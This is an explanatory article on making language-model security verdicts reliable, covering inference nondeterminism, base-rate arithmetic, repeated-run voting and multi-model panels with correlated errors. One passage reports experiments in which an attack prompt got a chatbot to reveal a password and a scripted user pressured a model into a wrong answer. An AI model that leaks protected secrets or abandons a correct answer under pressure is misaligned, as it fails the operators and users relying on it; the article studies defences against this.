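# Voting, confidence thresholds, rule-based checks and human review for language-model outputs in security work

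## What makes a model's security verdicts unreliable

Large language models are programs that generate text piece by piece, and security teams now give them work that used to require a specialist to read the material. Three tasks serve as running examples. In vulnerability detection, a model reads source code and reports flaws that an attacker could exploit. In alert triage, it sorts warnings from an organisation's network monitoring software into those to close and those to pursue. In filtering, it checks text entering or leaving another AI system and blocks what looks like an attack or a forbidden answer.

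A model's verdict is its answer on one case, such as "vulnerable" or "benign". A finding is a reported vulnerability that nobody has confirmed yet. A wrong verdict is either a false positive, which reports a harmless case as a threat or vulnerability, or a miss, which leaves a real one unreported. In the notation of *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026), V* is the set of exploitable weaknesses in a program and V̂ is the set that a scan reports. Recall is the share of real cases that the scan reports, |V̂ ∩ V*| / |V*|, and precision is the share of reported cases that are real, |V̂ ∩ V*| / |V̂|. Nobody knows V* for real software, so researchers measure recall against flaws that are already public. Precision can be even harder to measure. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,600 findings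 on four plugins for the website software WordPress. They had time to check only whether each report contained the one known flaw, so they could not count false positives.

### Why the same request gets different answers

For each position in its answer, a model computes a score s for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature, and draws one token at random. A high temperature flattens the probabilities. As T approaches zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches 1, so the choice becomes fixed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) distinguishes this deliberate randomness from variation caused by the server's arithmetic, the text the application assembles around a request, and the tools and live data the system consults. Fixing the seed for the random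 draw removes only the deliberate randomness.

Setting the temperature to zero, the usual advice for getting repeatable verdicts, is no longer possible with some current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature setting, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, which covers an earlier model in the series, allows only a value of 1.0 or none.

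Even at temperature zero, where that setting is available, a model can answer the same request differently. The standard explanation is Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The company sent one request about Richard Feynman to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

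The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the low-level routines (kernels) that do the sums split them up differently depending on the batch size. Other users' traffic therefore affects the order of the additions, which changes the last digits of the scores. Thinking Machines Lab showed that in ordinary serving, a server given exactly the same batch returns exactly the same result, so the variation does not come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had believed.

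Running a text in a batch instead of alone can change a model's answer through small rounding differences in its token scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured this on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B by comparing the top-scoring token when a text ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and all 62 were among the 1,405 steps where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. But an answer contains many steps, and one changed token can alter the rest of it. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed in at least one token between the two conditions, before the researchers trained the model to widen the gaps between leading scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in models that write out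 a long chain of reasoning first, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different reasoning and affect accuracy.

The number format matters too. In a second test, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changes in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in deployment, 45 in the more precise float16, and none in 32-bit arithmetic, which needs roughly twice the memory and computation. They also found no variation with 512-token texts at any batch size they tried, but with 256-token texts batching affected more than half of the steps. A team that checked its pipeline's repeatability only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that it had no problem.

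Engineers can remove this source of variation by writing kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts with such kernels, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. The developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, later reduced the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) instead keeps the fast kernels, recomputes tokens in a fixed order and rolls back those that differ, so only requests that need determinism require the extra computation. Organisations that run their own models can use these methods, but customers of a hosted service are limited to what the provider offers.

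Agents add a larger kind of variation. An agent is a model in a loop: it picks an action, such as opening a file or running a search, receives the result, and uses it to pick the next action. According to Hydari and Iqbal, a single different token can lead to a different tool call, after which the two runs work from different evidence. An agent that never opens the file containing the flaw will probably not report it, however well it reads code. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports that ten identical scans of the image library Pillow with gpt-5-mini returned between 125 and 147 findings each. Noumi and colleagues argue that every increase in a system's autonomy makes its runs less reproducible. They measure autonomy as the share of the uncertainty in the system's plan that its observations explain, which is zero for a script that always runs the same tools in the same order.

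The wording of a prompt can also affect a model's verdict. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) found, across three models and five programming languages, that changing one character of a request could turn the code a model wrote from secure to vulnerable. Judging code may be less sensitive to wording than writing it. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tests judging more cleanly by keeping the code fixed and changing only the text around it, such as the author's name or mention of an earlier verdict, so any systematic change in the verdict must come from that text. Neef and colleagues tried five prompts on each plugin and found that naming the type of flaw to look for generally raised detection, although MiniMax M2.5 did worst with one of the prompts that named the type.

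A deployed system sends the same instructions every day, so an error caused by their wording will recur every day, unlike errors from the other causes.

### Random and systematic error

A random error appears in only some runs on a case, while a systematic error appears in most or all of them. The experiment by Neef and colleagues produced an example of each. They tested six models on the four plugins, each with one known flaw, using the five prompts, and ran every combination three times.

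Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 11 of its 20 combinations of plugin and prompt in the first round, 14 in the second and 13 in the third. Nothing had changed between rounds, but in the second the model found the flaw in at least three combinations where it had missed it in the first, so those misses were random.

The systematic error was a missed flaw in a plugin called Responsive Lightbox. The flaw allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. All six models missed it under all five prompts in all three rounds, 90 attempts in total. The researchers confirmed the flaw by exploiting it. The plugin first "escapes" what a visitor types, rewriting the characters that could start a script, but then edits the escaped text in a way that makes it unsafe again. In the logs, the models that had reached this code took the escaping as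 proof of safety. The researchers suggest that the models may also have missed the flaw because it matters only when an administrator turns on an option that is off by default. For either reason, another attempt was unlikely to find it. The six models came from several developers, so their shared failure is also a warning about correlated errors, which limit what a panel of models can add.

The two kinds differ in degree. Let p be the probability that a model errs on a given case in a single run. More runs will expose the error at p = 0.1 but never at p = 1. At p = 0.6 the model sometimes gives the right answer, but it is wrong more often, so the more runs a team counts, the more certain the wrong verdict looks.

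A model can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the WordPress study, with the same outcome in all three rounds for 95% of its combinations, but it found the known flaw in 48% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent in 75% and found the flaw in 63%. Deterministic serving fixes which of its possible answers a model returns, so if that answer is wrong, the error repeats every time. It is still useful to engineers because repeatable faults are much easier to investigate. In *The Case for LLM Consistency Metrics in Cybersecurity (and Beyond)*, Akgul recommends that security teams monitor consistency as a proxy for trust but warns against relying on it alone. In a study with almost 3,000 participants, Akgul and co-authors found that automatic measures of consistency often disagreed with people's own judgement of whether answers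 were consistent, so these measures need to be used with care.

### Rare attacks and the base rate

A low error rate can still produce a queue made up mostly of false positives. What decides it is the base rate, the share of all cases examined that are real threats or vulnerabilities. Suppose monitoring software raises 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are attacks, and a model triages them with 95% recall, wrongly reporting 1% of the harmless ones. On average the result looks like this:

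| | Reported as attack | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless alerts | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

Precision is 9.5 / 109.4, or about 9%. An analyst has to open eleven or twelve reported alerts for each attack among them, although 99% of the model's verdicts are correct. (A rule that closed every alert unread would be correct 99.9% of the time, which is a fair measure of how little accuracy means here.)

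With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). When b is very small, precision depends mostly on f. In the example, raising recall from 95% to 100% increases precision only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% increases it to 49%. Test results can overstate a detector's precision in real use if attacks are more common in the test set. On a test set in which half the cases are attacks, the same model would have a precision of 99%.

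*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument long before language models. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions each leave traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are evidence of an attack. If a detector catches all of these and raises a false alarm on 1 harmless record in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of them, the share falls to 58%. With perfect recall but a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the share is about 2%, and Axelsson expected that people would then ignore the alarms. He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and that a useful detector might need a rate too low to achieve.

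Axelsson's figures were assumptions about an imaginary site. The base rate of malicious records is usually higher for a language model in triage, because older software has already discarded most of the harmless ones. It is still seldom high, and a filter that reads every message to a public chatbot is close to Axelsson's case.

### The measures and the errors they address

The arithmetic of the base rate is the same whether the hundred false alerts are random or systematic. The remedy is not.

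Running one model several times and taking a vote reduces only random error. A panel of different models can also catch one model's systematic error, as long as the others do not share it. A reviewing model told to refute a finding is meant to remove false positives that the first model would repeat if asked again. Confidence thresholds hold back verdicts with low scores. This catches both random and systematic errors when the score reflects the model's uncertainty, but it lets through errors the model makes with high confidence.

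Fixed rules and static analysis, which examines code without running it, give the same answer every time, so they can correct a model's systematic errors wherever someone has written a suitable rule. Execution tests run a proof of concept, which is an input or program that demonstrates the vulnerability. They remove both random and systematic false positives but don't catch flaws the model never reported. Human review is meant to catch the systematic errors that the automated checks all miss, and it depends on reviewers who are still willing to disagree with the model after a long run of correct verdicts.

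## Voting over repeated runs of one model

When a model's verdicts vary from run to run, the simplest remedy is to run it several times and take a vote. A team sends the same case to the same model n times, works out which outputs agree, and accepts a verdict if at least k of the n runs give it. Under this k-of-n rule, one run is enough when k = 1, a majority is needed when k is the smallest integer above n/2, and all runs must agree when k = n. The runs need some randomness, because extra runs add no information if the server returns the same text every time.

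Voting over repeated runs comes from work on school mathematics. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. This method, which they called self-consistency, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school word problems. The idea is that different chains of sound reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different answers. Weighting each answer by the probability the model gave it did not improve on the simple vote (74.1%), because the model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect chains of reasoning.

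Voting carries over only partly to security work. Wrong answers to an arithmetic problem can differ from run to run, so the right answer may win with 30% of the votes. When the only choices are "vulnerable" and "benign", all mistaken runs give the same wrong answer, so the right one needs more than half the votes.

Security tools use the method anyway. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) describes a detector for flaws in Python code. Its security agent takes a majority vote over three calls to one model. One call uses extended thinking at temperature 1.0, and the other two run without it at 0.7 and 0.9. The vote adds about $0.26 and, because the calls run in parallel, only about five seconds.

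### Which outputs count as the same

Counting votes on a single alert is trivial. A scan of a whole program returns a list of findings, so counting votes across runs first requires deciding which items on different lists are the same finding. Wang and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, but thought it could extend to open-ended text given a good test of whether two answers agree.

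Two findings usually count as the same if their file, line and vulnerability type match, but all three can differ between two reports of one flaw. If a visitor's input passes through several functions before it reaches a database, one run may cite the line where the input arrives and another the line where the query runs. One may call the problem "SQL injection" (an attacker slipping database commands into the input) and another "missing input validation". Strict matching splits the votes for this flaw, which may leave both reports below k. Loose matching combines the votes for two separate injection flaws in one file, so they look like a single well-supported finding.

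Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, counted a known flaw as found if the model reported the right type of flaw in the right project, regardless of location. In the same experiment, they counted a model's other reports as recurring only if the project, type, file and line all matched. They warn that other matching rules would change their percentages.

Noumi and colleagues encountered the problem when two customers complained that repeat scans of unchanged code returned different numbers of findings. Lowering the temperature could not have fixed this. If a run involves L random decisions, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way twice, the probability that two runs match throughout is at most κ^L. With κ = 0.99 and L = 500, that limit is about 0.7%. Their remedy makes the reports comparable even though the runs are not. The software removes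 duplicate findings by comparing a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the content), sorts the findings in a fixed order, and takes severity ratings from a table instead of asking a model. Choosing what goes into the hash still involves the same matching problem.

Software can also compare two texts by meaning, but imperfectly. For *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers to each of 100 prompts from three small open models and had people rate how similar pairs of answers were. The best automated consistency metric had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with these ratings, where 1 would mean that it ordered the answers exactly as people did. On pairs of answers from the Llama and Gemma models, four standard similarity measures correlated with people's ratings at 0.82 to 0.91 for simple reading-comprehension questions, but only at 0.58 to 0.70 for prompts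 from real users.

The researchers left out coding questions because participants might not have been able to judge them, so these figures do not cover vulnerability reports. There is little reason to expect reports to be easier, since two of them can share almost every word but name different functions. Akgul advises security teams to log several samples for each decision and to recalibrate their consistency metric against human judgement in every new domain and after each major model update.

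A pipeline can avoid most of the problem by choosing the locations before the model runs. The scanner in *The History Is the Detector* uses fixed rules to list candidate lines, then asks the model for a verdict on each, so every run votes on the same lines.

### The arithmetic of a majority

Let q be the probability that one run gives the right verdict on a particular case. If the runs are independent of one another once the case is fixed, the probability that a majority of n runs is right is

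Σ C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^(n−j), summed over every j greater than n/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. For five runs this comes to 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵. A q of 0.7 becomes 0.84. But a q of 0.4 becomes 0.32, because voting amplifies whichever verdict the model already favours.

A workload mixes cases of both kinds. Suppose the model has a q of 0.9 on 80% of cases and 0.2 on the other 20%. One run is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the time. As n grows, the majority becomes almost certainly right on the easy cases and almost certainly wrong on the hard ones, so overall accuracy approaches 80%, the share of cases where the right answer is the most common one. Five runs raise overall accuracy to 80.5%, a gain of only about four points, and lower accuracy on the hard cases from 20% to 6%. The five-run result is slightly above the 80% limit because the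 majority is still right on that 6% of hard cases, a share that falls toward zero with more runs.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) proves the general result and tests it on 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, using questions on mathematics and general knowledge. Going from two runs to thirty raised the vote's accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the question set. On grade-school mathematics, a single run was right on 34.3% of questions and at least one of thirty runs was right on 54.4%, but a vote cannot pick out one right answer among 29 wrong ones.

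Most of these models gave their answer before any reasoning, which probably made the runs more alike. The two that reasoned first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from thirty runs. Raising the temperature of one Qwen model spread the extra samples over different wrong answers and left the accuracy of the vote unchanged. Larger current models would give different numbers, but the limit doesn't depend on the model or the subject.

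Adding runs also soon stopped improving results on a security task. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tests a guard for decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members vote on proposals that software then carries out on a blockchain. The guard looks for proposals whose descriptions do not match what their code would do. On 144 labelled proposals, recall rose from 93.2% with one run to 97.7% with three, and stayed there with five and seven. Each run cost $0.016 at GPT-4o prices.

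The percentages correspond to 44 malicious proposals. A single run missed three, and every larger vote recovered the same two borderline ones, which the single run had missed by chance. Voting barely changed the number of false positives, which the published scores imply was 16 with one run, 15 with three and 16 with seven. About a quarter of the reports were still wrong, for reasons that recurred. The deployed guard uses five runs for what the paper calls a small stability margin, although three did as well at 60% of the cost.

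### Any run, majority or unanimity

The choice of k trades misses against false positives. Take 100 suspicious places in a program, of which 10 are real vulnerabilities. In any one run the model reports each real one with probability 0.7 and each harmless one with probability 0.1. If all these errors are random, five runs give the following averages:

| Rule | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 70% | 44% |
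| Any of five runs | 99.8% | 21% |
| Majority (three of five) | 84% | 92% |
| Unanimity (five of five) | 17% | 99.9% |

Accepting a finding that any run reports catches nearly all real flaws, since a flaw is missed only when all n runs miss it, but it also accepts every run's false positives. Requiring all runs to agree removes most false positives but misses any flaw that even one run misses. Majority voting finds more real flaws than a single run and produces fewer false positives, so it seems the obvious choice.

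If the same errors are systematic, the model reports the same seven real flaws and nine harmless places in every run, and never reports the other three flaws or any other harmless place. One run still has 70% recall and 44% precision, and so does every other rule in the table.

Actual models fall somewhere between the two, and the web-plugin study by Neef and colleagues shows how differently. The researchers did not test voting rules, but for four models their figures on the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt are enough to work out how often each rule would have found the known flaw over the three rounds:

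| Model | One run (average) | Any of three | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.7 of 20 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 9.7 of 20 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.7 of 20 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Codex GPT-5.4 | 9.3 of 20 | 11 | 9 | 8 |

Five of the 20 combinations involved Responsive Lightbox, the plugin whose flaw no model found. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw at least once in each of the other 15, so its remaining misses were random and "any run" removed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results varied so little between runs that repetition helped very little. It missed the flaw in all three runs for ten combinations, five of them outside Responsive Lightbox. Majority voting barely improved results for any of the four models.

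Two of the six models, both from the Qwen family, gave the same outcome in all three rounds for only half of their combinations. Qwen 3.5 still found the known flaw seven times in every round, so it would have looked perfectly stable if only the totals were compared.

The table counts one known flaw per plugin and leaves out false positives, which makes "any run" look better than it is. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing only validated findings. For each model, it measured the overlap between two runs as the number of vulnerabilities found in both divided by the number found in either. The overlap ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, and an average run found roughly 68% to 91% of the two runs' combined total. Because these were real vulnerabilities, at least some of the variation between runs comes from random misses that a second run can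 catch.

The same variation can mislead anyone comparing two set-ups using one run of each. In that study, one change to the information given to GPT-5.5 appeared to reduce the number of findings by 17 in the first run and increase it by 5 in the second.

The value of the "any run" rule depends on what happens to its output. If a quick, reliable test can discard the false positives afterwards, a long list does little harm. If the output goes straight to an analyst, reviewing the false positives from five runs may take more time than the extra flaws are worth. Unanimity suits actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as automatically blocking a customer's account, provided that something else catches the many cases it misses.

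### What recurs when models scan code

Voting to remove false positives relies on the assumption that real findings recur across runs and false ones do not. The Snyk study provides the most direct evidence for this assumption, but also two good counterexamples.

Tal and colleagues at Snyk, a company that sells code-scanning software, scanned ten small JavaScript applications five times with each of six configurations, for 300 scans in all. One configuration was Snyk Code, the company's static analysis product, which gave identical results in all five runs. Its 44 findings served as the reference list. The other 250 scans used Claude models at different effort settings (Opus 4.6 at two, Opus 4.7 at one, and Sonnet 4.6 at two).

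When a model found something on the reference list, it usually found it again. Counting each configuration separately, 134 of 158 such findings appeared in all five runs. Only 22 of the 161 other reports did, and 80 appeared just once. A majority vote would have kept 57 of these other reports. Requiring all five runs to agree would have cut that to 22, but would also have discarded 24 findings that Snyk's tool confirmed.

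Snyk sells the tool that defines a correct answer, and the researchers state that the benchmark measures agreement with that tool. Extra reports may therefore be correct, and some reference findings may not be exploitable. The matching rules may also explain part of the contrast. A model could match a reference finding by reporting the right type anywhere in the project, but an extra report counted as recurring only if it was reported again on the same line. The gap is probably too large for matching to explain all of it, but applying the same strict test to both groups would probably narrow it.

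The extra reports also varied widely between models. Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, of which 37 appeared in only one run. Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five, all of which appeared in more than one run. Voting would therefore remove much of Sonnet's list but little of Opus's.

The counterexamples are two reports of SQL injection that every model configuration made in every run, 25 times out of 25. In one application, the code built a database query from a visitor's input and passed it to a function named dbQuery. That function was a stand-in that printed the query and returned an empty list, so there was no database to attack. In another application, the code inserted an identifier directly into a command that deletes database records. This second report was probably correct. Snyk's tool had not listed the flaw, but the researchers call the omission a likely gap in their own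 product.

No value of k can separate these two reports. If the models cited the same line each time, the two, one a mistake and the other a discovery, account for ten of the 22 extra reports that recurred in all five runs. Somebody has to read what dbQuery does or try the attack to tell them apart.

On the largest application, Opus 4.6 at high effort gave the same result in all five runs, each time missing every path-traversal flaw (one that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder) on the reference list. A triage model can likewise repeat its verdicts exactly and still close alerts about real attacks.

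gpt-5-mini's results varied across the ten identical scans of Pillow, although it received the same 8,115 candidate locations each time. No run reported more than 147 locations, but the ten runs together reported 243 different ones. Of these, 56 appeared in every run and 55 appeared in one run.

The model gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 93.1% of the candidates, but 23% of the locations it reported recurred in every run. The difference is a base-rate effect. Most candidates were harmless and the model classified them as harmless every time, which raises the agreement rate without making the reported findings more consistent. The 23% figure is the relevant one for a security team.

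Changed verdicts also clustered by batch. The model judged candidates in small batches from the same file, and the 509 candidates that flipped between "buggy" and "false positive" were in 153 of 1,345 batches. Flips were strongly correlated within batches but not across them. One change in the model's reasoning apparently flips several verdicts at once, so agreeing judgements from the same batch are weaker evidence than the same number from separate runs.

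Extra runs reported new locations, but fewer each time. Averaged over all possible selections of runs, the second run added 32 locations and the third added 18. Three runs covered 76% of the 243 locations, and five covered 86%. Statistical extrapolation gives an estimated total of about 302 locations that this set-up could ever report. Nobody confirmed these findings by running code, so an unknown share of the added locations are false positives.

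One check on that is the 21 vulnerabilities in the tested version of Pillow that its developers later disclosed and fixed. A typical run reported one of them, and the ten runs together reported four. More runs could not have found 16 of the 21, because the fixed rules that chose the candidates had not selected them or had filtered them out before they reached the model.

The study also compared the cost and coverage of gpt-5-mini with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.5. One gpt-5-mini run cost about $161 and covered 78% of the findings that GPT-5.5 reported in a single $900 run. Ten runs covered at least 97% but cost about $1,600. The comparison favours gpt-5-mini only if the goal is to cover findings that have not been confirmed.

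Agreement figures from other studies may measure more than a model's judgement. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 prompts and repair them. Two static analysis tools then determined whether each program's verdict was pass, partial or fail. Over ten runs, an average of 80.7% of a prompt's verdicts matched the most common one, and about 8 of the 26 prompts got the same verdict every time.

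However, the models wrote new code in each run, so two different verdicts from the tools may both be right because they concern different programs. Voting over such verdicts would be meaningless, since a program that failed does not become safer because nine others passed. The 80.7% describes how predictable code generation and checking are together, which is useful to know before relying on them, but it is not comparable with the 93.1% from Pillow.

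### Withholding a verdict, or asking for another output

A majority rule with an odd number of runs always produces a verdict, even on a three-to-two split. A stricter rule can leave such cases open. In *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) let the vote return "no consensus" when no answer reaches k votes. They distinguish three quantities that a single accuracy figure does not show separately: accuracy, the share of all questions that get a right answer; yield, the share that get any answer; and trust, the share of given answers that are right. Raising k can never increase accuracy or yield, but teams raise it in the hope of increasing trust.

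The main test used 500 notes by heart surgeons and anaesthetists, from which Llama 3 8B had to extract facts about the patient. On the hardest item, the severity of a leaking heart valve, a single run was right 70% of the time and ordinary voting raised this to 74%. The strictest rules discarded some answers, and 93% of those that remained were right. The task is far from security and the model is old, but a triage queue involves the same trade-off between keeping more answers and having a larger share of them right.

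The earlier mixture of easy and hard cases shows what the trade costs. Of five runs, let at least four have to agree, on either verdict:

| Rule | Cases with a verdict | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 100% | 76% |
| Four of five agree | 88% | 83% |
| All five agree | 54% | 88% |

Unanimity leaves nearly half of the cases without a verdict, and 12% of the remaining verdicts are still wrong. Most of these errors are hard cases on which all five runs made the same mistake. If the model always failed on the hard cases, instead of being right one time in five, requiring unanimity would lower accuracy from 72% for a single run to 70% for the unanimous verdicts, because the rule would discard some of the easy cases and none of the hard ones. Since all the runs can agree on a wrong answer, the share of agreeing votes is a doubtful confidence score. A panel of different models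 may help with these cases.

When a system checks a text before sending it, as in filtering, it can also discard the text and generate a new one. Watts and Sokol call this repeated checking with regeneration in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. A generator writes a response, and n runs of a checking model each approve or reject it. If fewer than k approve, the generator writes another, and this repeats until a response passes.

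Let b be the share of generated responses that are bad, and let each checker approve a good response with probability g and a bad one with probability h. The probability that a good response passes is the sum of C(n, j) g^j (1 − g)^(n−j) over every j from k to n. Call it G, and call the same sum with h in place of g H. The share of bad responses among those that the system sends is then

bH / (bH + (1 − b)G).

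This is the base-rate formula again, with good and bad exchanged. The average compute used, in units of one generated response, is (1 + nc) / (bH + (1 − b)G), where c is the compute for one check. The checkers can be inaccurate as long as they approve good responses more often than bad ones, and extra votes widen that difference. Unlike in a majority vote, the right answer doesn't have to be the most common one, because the loop can reject any number of bad responses before it accepts a good one.

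Watts and Sokol tried this on two narrow tasks with old models. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong answer in 62% of unchecked trials and in 15.6% with six checkers, at 6.6 times the cost. In the second, one attack prompt got a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 to reveal a password in 22% of unchecked trials and in 3.2% with six checkers. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its formulas reproduce its predicted rates only with a threshold of three, so anyone copying the settings should recalculate them.

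In theory, the failure rate falls exponentially as the budget grows, but how steeply it falls depends on whether checkers are equally likely to approve every bad response. Assuming that checkers approve every bad response at the same average rate, Watts and Sokol estimate that the password bot could reach one failure in a trillion at 41 times the cost of an unchecked response. The estimate rises to 160 times when they use a separate approval rate for each of their 50 sampled responses, because the bad responses that checkers tend to approve pass repeatedly.

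Both estimates rest on those 50 samples. The proof requires that some safe response has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one, and Watts and Sokol say that nobody can fully guarantee this when the number of possible responses is so large. If the generator can produce a kind of bad response that the checking model always approves, adding more checkers cannot reduce the failure rate below the level set by that response.

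## Voting across different models

A panel of different models may catch a mistake that one model repeats in every run. Each model on the panel judges the same case, and a k-of-n rule combines their verdicts. The panel's value depends on how often its models are wrong on the same cases.

### The jury theorem and its two premises

The usual argument for panels rests on a jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. An odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is right. The theorem assumes competence (each voter is right with the same probability q, above 1/2) and independence (one voter's errors don't help predict another's). The majority is then right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows. With q = 0.7, a majority of nine voters is right about 90% of the time. If q is below 1/2, adding voters makes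 the majority less likely to be right, as it does for repeated runs.

A panel of models can lack the competence that voting requires even if every member has a good overall score, because most members may do worse than a coin toss on subtle flaws. Independence is harder to get, because if all the voters find the same cases difficult, their errors coincide even though they never communicate.

Engineers met this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where several teams write a program from the same specification and the system takes the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program, and the researchers ran each on a million test inputs. Individually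 the versions were very reliable, but more than one version failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than independent failures would produce. Some programmers had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that caused failures on the same awkward inputs.

Language models probably have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same public text.

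### The effective number of votes

Suppose all n members of a panel have the same error rate, and let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the members err on exactly the same cases. Score each member 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and call the variance of that score σ². The share of members that are wrong then has variance

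σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For m independent members the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0 every member counts in full. With any positive ρ, m stays below 1/ρ however many models join the panel.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It tested them on language inference rather than security, using 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two hypotheses. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

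On MNLI the mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five of them were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more models with similar correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single model | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
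| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The last column shows a simulation in which each model keeps its own error rates but errs independently. The real panel scored 8 to 22 points below the simulated one and beat its best member only once, by a margin small enough to be noise.

Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been from independent judges. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli estimates that independent judges would be wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

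The obvious fixes did little. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed the correlation, and asking the models to reason first raised it to 0.456. Weighting votes by each model's accuracy brought the panel to 72.2%. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro helped more, adding 1.3 points. Pairs of models from different developers were only slightly less correlated than pairs from the same developer, at 0.39 against about 0.44. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60.

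The figure of 2.18 may not apply directly to security work. The researcher deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some "errors" are defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the low figure, though, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Comparing the panel with its best member also favours the single model, since a team can identify that member only by grading all of them on labelled cases. Newer models have also replaced most of the nine.

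### The co-failure ceiling

The effective number of votes describes how much the vote count varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) starts from the co-failure rate β, the share of cases on which every model in the pool is wrong. Any method that returns one of the models' answers must also be wrong on those cases, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. This limit applies to majority votes, routers (which choose one model for each case) and cascades (which run a cheap model first and pass its doubtful cases to another). It does not apply to methods that write a new answer from several existing ones.

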